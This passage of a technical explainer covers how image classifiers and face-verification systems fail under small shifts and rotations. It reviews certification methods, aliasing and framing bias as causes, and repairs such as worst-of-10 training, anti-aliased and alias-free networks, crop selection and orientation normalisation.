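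Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Fischer and colleagues allowed a 1% chance, and Li and colleagues allowed 0.1%. These figures limit the chance that an unlucky sample made the vote look more decisive than it is. They are not the share of angles at which the answer changes. Among 10,000 certificates, a tester should expect at most about 100 errors at the 1% level and 10 at the 0.1% level.

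### Why interpolation breaks the argument

Rotating a picture by 15° twice doesn't give the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once, because the software interpolates twice. After an attacker rotates the picture, the system votes on slightly different copies from those in the proof, so the formula no longer applies.

Fischer and colleagues dealt with this by calculating an upper limit on the ℓ2 distance between the twice-turned and once-turned pictures, then making each vote resistant to pixel changes of that size. They made the votes resistant by adding random noise to many copies of each turned picture and taking a vote among those copies. One CIFAR-10 test used 50 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each, or 750,000 runs of the network per picture, and took about 90 seconds.

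Li and colleagues used no random angles for rotations. Their method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), works as follows:

1. Turn the picture by closely spaced angles across the range.
2. At each angle, vote over copies with random pixel noise. This gives a distance R, and no pixel change smaller than R can alter the vote.
3. Calculate the largest ℓ2 distance between any picture in the range and the nearest of the tested ones.
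4. Certify the whole range if this distance is smaller than R at every tested angle and the winning label is always the same.

For shifts, the method did use a vote over random movements. It rounded these movements to whole pixels and filled the borders with a mirror image, so the simple argument worked.

| Pictures and rotation range | Certified by Fischer and colleagues (2020) | Certified by TSS |
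|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 82% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 37% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 22% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 16%, against random rotations only | 30.4% |

The 16% is not a worst-case figure, because Fischer and colleagues calculated the interpolation error for only a sample of angles. Calculating it for every angle took too long on ImageNet. Li and colleagues reported the first meaningful worst-case certificates on the full ImageNet collection, which took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per picture.

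Certification also lowers accuracy. The smoothed ImageNet network classified 46.2% of unrotated images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. When Li and colleagues searched for harmful rotations, accuracy fell to 37.8% for the smoothed network and 37.0% for the ordinary one. The smoothed network had a proof for 30.4% of the images but was hardly more robust in practice. Smoothing did help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the same kind of search over ±30° was 69.4% for the smoothed network and 21.4% for the ordinary one.

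An operator who doesn't need a proof can use the simple vote alone. Fischer and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 picture at the worst of 100 random rotations. An ordinary network scored 26%, and a vote over 1,000 rotated copies raised this to 85%. The vote took about one second per picture.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the chosen range, which may not match the movements that occur in use. Li and colleagues certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures for shifts of up to 20 pixels, but these pictures are only 32 pixels wide. A sideways shift of 20 pixels leaves 12 columns of the original and fills the rest with a mirror image, which no camera would produce.

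The proof also depends on how the software transforms the picture. DeepG and Super-DeepG assume bilinear interpolation, and Li and colleagues blacked out everything outside a central circle before classifying a rotated picture. A tilted camera records the scene again instead of interpolating a stored photograph. The new picture has different noise and new content at the edges, so it may lie outside the set that the proof covers.

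Most of these certificates concern stored test pictures, but an installed system may receive a picture that is already tilted. Fischer and colleagues explain that proving the tilted picture robust isn't enough, because turning it back doesn't restore the original pixels. Their strictest method calculates a range of values for each pixel that covers every original that could have produced the received picture. With a less strict method, based on typical interpolation errors, they certified that the model gave 91 of 100 rotated MNIST digits the same, correct label as their originals.

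Proof time grows quickly when movements are combined. The example kiosk allows 8° of roll and shifts of 15% of the picture's width and 12% of its height. Dividing this range into steps of 1° and 0.2 pixels gives about 60 million pieces. Super-DeepG took 1.3 seconds for the 100 pieces in its MNIST shift test. At that speed, a single kiosk picture would take more than nine days, even if it were as small as an MNIST digit and the kiosk's network were as simple as the one in that test. Smoothing can cover some combinations, and Li and colleagues certified 26.6% of ImageNet pictures for rotation with changes of brightness and slight pixel noise. But *GSmooth* (2022) notes that both smoothing methods handle only simple transformations that are easy to analyse mathematically.

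A homography can't reveal the far side of a head or hide one chair leg behind another. Durand and colleagues mention earlier certificates for camera movement that don't assume a flat scene, but these need a 3D point cloud of the scene. Objects can also move separately while the camera stays still. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the pixels of each object separately and then combine them into one image. They tested this on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the shape of every part is known.

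The bounding experiments used small networks. The largest that Cohen and colleagues verified had seven layers, five of them convolutional, far fewer than a current vision-language model has. Smoothing works with larger networks because it uses only their answers, but it has to run them thousands of times per picture.

None of these methods has certified a complete face verification system. The last step, comparing the two embeddings, would be fairly easy to include because the passport photograph's embedding is fixed, so its inner product with the live embedding is another weighted sum. But a proof would also have to bound the outputs of the detector and the alignment software, which can switch to a different face or move a landmark after a small change. Pérez and colleagues' proofs for edited faces rarely succeeded, and they started from generated faces and skipped detection and alignment.

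## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

When a model changes its answer after a small movement, the right repair depends on the cause, and may be different training, a different design, or only an extra preprocessing step. If the controls show no effect from blur or borders, the tester should next check for aliasing inside the network and for training photographs that show objects in too few positions and sizes.

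### Aliasing

Most convolutional networks shrink their maps of matches several times to save computation. The simplest way is to keep every second value. Take the row

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the row shifts by one place, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same step gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The one-pixel shift has changed every value that the next layer receives. Averaging over all positions should remove the effect of location, but here the average changes from 0 to 1.

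The sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, explains the error. To record a repeating pattern, the sampling frequency must be at least twice the pattern's highest frequency. This pattern repeats every two pixels, so one value every two pixels is too few. Similarly, wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per turn.

Shifting the row by two places changes nothing. In a network that shrinks its maps repeatedly, the result stays exactly the same only if the shift is a multiple of the product of the shrinking factors. Azulay and Weiss give this product as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible shifts is certain to leave the result unchanged. They also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time with early layers, and more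 often with deeper ones.

### Photographs that centre their subjects

People tend to put the subject in the middle of a photograph and fill much of the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn to label these pictures perfectly without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

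One study measured how typical each test picture was by comparing it with its ten most similar training pictures, using ResNet50 embeddings. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the labels of the most typical pictures but often changed those of the least typical. The three networks tested had similar failure rates, which is consistent with a cause in their shared training data.

### Telling the causes apart

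Azulay and Weiss separated the effects of aliasing and unfamiliar framing by training a small network that never shrinks its feature maps. On CIFAR-10 pictures, its prediction stayed the same after any shift, even when the objects were smaller than any in its training data. A similar network that did shrink its maps was about as accurate, at roughly 80%, but its predictions changed when the pictures were shifted. Unfamiliar framing alone therefore wasn't enough to cause shift failures. Aliasing makes them possible, and the network learns to compensate for it only in familiar pictures.

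Retraining a large network without shrinking is usually too expensive, but a tester can run two cheaper checks:

- Place the object on a plain background and move it one pixel at a time, over at least twice the combined shrinking factor. If the score rises and falls with that period, aliasing is the likely cause. For a transformer, the period to look for is the width of a patch.
- Sort the test pictures by similarity to the training pictures and compare failure rates. If the failures are mostly in unusual pictures, framing is part of the problem. When the training data are secret, another network's confidence can serve as a weaker substitute.

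These checks are for shifts. Convolution does not generally protect against rotation or scaling, so a network can fail on an unfamiliar angle even without aliasing.

### Training on moved pictures

Engstrom and colleagues found that the obvious repair, training on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training pictures, was not enough on ImageNet, so they also tried worst-of-10 training. For each picture, the software makes ten random copies and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

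Their other repair, voting, needs no retraining. The system makes several copies of the input image, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of its width, classifies them, and returns the most common label.

| Training (ImageNet, ResNet-50) | Unmoved pictures | One random movement | Worst case on the grid | Worst case with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 63% | 31% | 40% |
| Random movements | 66% | 69% | 33% | 44% |
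| Worst-of-10 | 76% | 73% | 53% | 56% |

Random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by less than two percentage points and lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures by ten. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by more than 21 points without lowering accuracy on unmoved pictures. Random augmentation probably helped less because most random copies are already easy for the network, so it learns little from them about the few that cause errors.

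Random augmentation did better on CIFAR-10, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59%. Worst-of-10 training reached 69%, and the best combination of training on wider movements and voting reached 82%. Removing the random crops from standard ImageNet training lowered worst-case accuracy from 31% to 17%.

Voting can lower accuracy on unmoved pictures if the network wasn't trained on rotated ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy dropped from 93% to 80%, while that of the network trained with worst-of-10 improved slightly. Voting also multiplies the computation needed to run the network by the number of copies.

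Training on one kind of image change may not help with another. Azulay and Weiss trained one network on pictures shrunk and placed on a black background, and another on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each became more stable mainly within the range of sizes it had seen. A retest that alters images with the same code used in training can therefore make a repair look more general than it is. The size of the training movements also matters in face verification, where training with overly large misalignments made encoders worse on good photographs.

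### Why resistance to pixel changes doesn't help

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether training against pixel attacks also protects a model from rotations and shifts. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value.

| Network | Unmoved pictures | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99% | 90% | 71% | 26% |
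| MNIST, trained against pixel attacks | 99% | 34% | 72% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93% | 66% | 25% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel attacks | 80% | 59% | 21% | 6% |

On MNIST, the training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against the worst combination by about three points but lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures by about twelve.

Pixel attacks and movements hardly overlap. Even a slight movement takes an image far outside a typical ℓ∞ limit, so a network trained on pixel attacks within that limit is never trained on anything like it. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the two, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. A system that faces both kinds of change therefore needs to be trained and tested on both.

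### Blurring before sampling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) attacks aliasing directly by blurring each map before the network discards values. Its example uses max pooling, a common step that replaces each value with the largest in a small window and then keeps every second result. Take the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and a window of two:

1. The larger value in each neighbouring pair gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
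2. Keeping every second value gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first shifts by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.
3. Suppose the network blurs the row before discarding values, giving each value a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter. The two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

The blurred results still differ, but both average 0.75, so a network that averages over positions at this point gets the same number.

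In ResNet50, the strongest blur raised the chance that two shifted copies get the same label from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers raised that chance by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring removes information, and made labels change about 17% less often during slight rotations. It adds at most 12% to the running time of a smaller network, but the network has to be retrained with the blur in place.

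Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for small objects on a black background. Blurring can't fully prevent aliasing because later steps create new fine detail. In one of their examples, a signal and its shifted copy become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and sampling. Both add up to 8, but the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, which leaves totals of 0 and 6.

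### Alias-free networks

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, removed this remaining source of aliasing. A step with a sharp threshold creates detail of unlimited fineness, which no finite map can hold. They replaced it with a polynomial whose coefficients the network learns:

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency. The network can therefore enlarge the map, apply the polynomial, filter out detail too fine for the original size, and shrink the map again without aliasing. The network also uses a modified normalisation step, which rescales values between layers, and this change accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

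*Alias-Free ViT* applied the idea to transformers in October 2025. Cutting a picture into patches samples it coarsely, and ordinary attention compares patches whose contents change when the picture shifts. The new design builds its patches in steps and filters before each reduction in resolution. Its attention compares feature maps, called channels, by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the total stays the same.

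Both teams compared their networks with adaptive sampling, the method from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. It uses a fixed rule to choose which set of values to keep. In the row 0, 1, 0, 1, a rule that picks the larger total would keep the ones whether the row starts with 0 or 1.

| Network (ImageNet, cyclic shifts) | Accuracy | Same label after a random whole-pixel shift | Same label after a random half-pixel shift | Training time |
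|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, standard | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 100% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 418 hours |
| XCiT-Small transformer, standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

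Adaptive sampling added about 11% to the training time of ConvNeXt and 42% to that of the transformer. It helps much less with half-pixel shifts than with whole-pixel ones, and real camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. The alias-free designs handle both kinds of shift but take five to seven times as long to train. The alias-free ConvNeXt also takes more than six times as long to process a picture. Michaeli and colleagues suggest that better-optimised software could close much of the gap.

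The exact guarantee for the ConvNeXt version covers only cyclic shifts with ideal interpolation. Moving a face across a perfectly uniform background is the same as a cyclic shift, so the guarantee could apply to some controlled photographs. For realistic shifts of up to 10 pixels, the ConvNeXt version's worst-case accuracy was at most 2.9 points above the standard network's. The alias-free transformer also beat its standard version and three other transformers under realistic shifts of up to 6 pixels.

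Robustness to shifts that is built into a network also holds for unfamiliar pictures. When Michaeli and colleagues added noise, blur and other damage to the test pictures, shifts still did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy. For the networks without the alias-free changes, the share of accuracy lost to shifts grew from 5% to as much as 23% as the damage got worse.

### Equivariant networks

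A designer can build rotation into a network in a similar way. A layer applies each template in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and produces a map for each. If the picture is rotated by a quarter turn, the maps rotate too and swap places, so the average over all positions and all four orientations stays the same.

The repair suits microscope slides and aerial photographs, which have no natural upright direction. It helps less with a phone that tilts by 5°, because covering four orientations guarantees nothing at the angles between them. Adding orientations narrows the gaps but requires more computation and interpolation. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), Singhal, Feng and colleagues point out that the approach doesn't extend to changes of 3D viewpoint.

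Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteed invariance for every possible pattern may lower accuracy on photographs with a strong framing bias. In such photographs, position and orientation are useful clues, and an invariant network can't use them.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and give it a more stable input. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works as follows:

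1. Consider every possible crop of a fixed size, such as 140 by 140 pixels from a picture of 224 by 224.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on its pixel values.
3. Pick the crop with the highest score, provided it scores higher than its eight neighbours.
4. Pass only that crop to the network.

If the picture shifts by one pixel, most of the same crops are still available, one position over. Their pixels are unchanged, so they get the same scores. The highest-scoring crop is therefore usually the same as before, and the network receives identical input.

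The score doesn't need to indicate where the object is. In one version, Shifman and Weiss multiply the crop's pixels by a fixed pattern of random numbers, add up the products and keep the remainder after a division. This choice is arbitrary, but identical crops always get identical scores.

The guarantee comes from counting. A 224-pixel picture has 85 × 85 positions for a 140-pixel crop. The original and all its one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 different crops, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it is one of the shared crops is

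(83/87)² = 91%

For a picture n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the general formula is

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For a shift limit of 9 pixels, the guarantee falls to 42%. Actual results should be better, because a network often gives the same answer for two different crops.

| DINOv2 on realistic shifts | Without crop selection | With the random score |
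|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Same nearest neighbour after every one-pixel shift | 62% | 95% |
| Same label after every one-pixel shift | 93% | 99% |
| Same nearest neighbour after every shift of up to 9 pixels | 27% | 61% |

The method loses little accuracy considering that it discards 61% of the picture's area. A smaller crop would give a stronger guarantee but lower accuracy. The discarded part might contain the answer to a question about a document or a crowded scene, so the method is better suited to pictures with one main subject.

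This repair covers only whole-pixel shifts. A rotation or half-pixel shift changes the pixel values and therefore the scores. Two photographs taken separately also contain different camera noise, which could completely change the random score. Shifman and Weiss also tried a smoother score, which favours large bright or dark regions and gave similar results. The smoother score may cope better with noise, but they tested it on crops of stored photographs, so an operator should check it on pairs of photographs taken separately.

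### Turning the picture upright

Software can also normalise a picture's orientation before recognition. Singhal and colleagues do this with FoCal, which needs no training of its own. It makes several versions of the picture, such as eight rotations 45° apart, and picks the version t(x) with the lowest energy:

E(t(x)) = γ₁ E_CLIP(t(x)) + γ₂ E_diffusion(t(x))

The energy is low for pictures that look typical. E_CLIP is low when the encoder CLIP finds a strong match with one category. E_diffusion is low when the image generator Stable Diffusion can accurately predict the random noise added to the picture. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the two terms.

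Turning the picture by 45° gives the same eight versions, apart from interpolation errors, so the same one should be chosen. FoCal matched or beat an earlier normaliser on every collection of small pictures that normaliser had been trained for. On ImageNet, which the earlier normaliser had not been trained on, FoCal led by up to 11 percentage points. Learned normalisers can therefore fail on new kinds of pictures, just as classifiers do.

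The choice of version can be unstable too. Suppose two orientations of a round clock have energies of 5.01 and 5.02. A 3° tilt that changes either energy by 0.02 can reverse their order, and the recogniser then receives a picture turned by 45° or more. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that even a consistently chosen version may be one that the recogniser handles badly.

This makes the repair more useful for pictures that arrive sideways or upside down than for small tilts. An operator could run it only when a picture doesn't look upright. In a preliminary experiment, a simple check for this, which compared the picture with quarter-turned copies, was 95% accurate. At a kiosk where nearly everyone is upright, even a 5% error rate could affect more travellers than the repair helps. Face alignment is safer there because it measures the angle from the eyes instead of choosing the version that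 looks most typical.

FoCal can also handle some changes of viewpoint by using another model to generate views from other sides. This raised accuracy from 12% to 62% on the hardest views in one collection of 3D objects. The generator has to invent surfaces that the original picture doesn't show, so the method is unsuitable for deciding whether two faces belong to the same person. It is also slow because it has to generate and score every candidate view.

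### Repairs for large pretrained models

Training on more pictures has not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss found it in OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned pictures. The alias-free transformer shows that redesigning the model still works, but the version in the table has only about 26 million parameters. Training for seven times as long would be a serious expense for a model trained on billions of pictures.

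Most users of a large encoder can't retrain it, but they can use voting, crop selection or orientation normalisation, which work outside the model. The experiments on these methods measured labels, embeddings and object outlines, so an operator who uses them with a vision-language model should test the text answers separately.

In face verification, the operator also has to recalibrate κ before comparing error rates, because retraining the encoder or averaging the scores of several copies changes the distribution of similarity scores.

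### Matching the repair to the symptom

After any repair, the tester should repeat the original search over the whole range, not just at the angle that failed. Engstrom and colleagues found that failing angles often have working angles between them, so a repair may fix 10° and leave 12° broken. The retest should also include unmoved pictures and pictures whose answers must change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair | Retest |
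|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises and falls regularly as the object moves across the picture | Aliasing, or a coarse patch grid | Blurring or an alias-free design; crop selection if retraining is impossible | Realistic shifts, including fractions of a pixel |
| Failures are mostly in pictures with small or off-centre objects | Framing bias in the training photographs | More varied photographs and worst-of-10 training | New photographs from the place of use |
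| Random movements rarely cause errors, but a grid finds many | Training that rarely includes the worst movements | Worst-of-10 training, then voting | A finer grid over the same range |
| The model resists pixel attacks but fails after a slight movement | Training that covered only pixel changes | Training on both kinds of change | Each kind separately, then both together |
| Small tilts are harmless, but sideways pictures fail | Unfamiliar orientation | An equivariant network or orientation normalisation | Upright pictures, angles between the candidates, and pairs such as 6 and 9 |
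| Errors appear when new surfaces come into view | Unfamiliar viewpoint | Training on more views, or a second photograph | Real photographs of new objects |
| A face pair fails only when the detected landmarks move | Alignment error | Better landmark software, or an encoder trained on slight misalignments | The complete system, with κ recalibrated on unmoved pictures |
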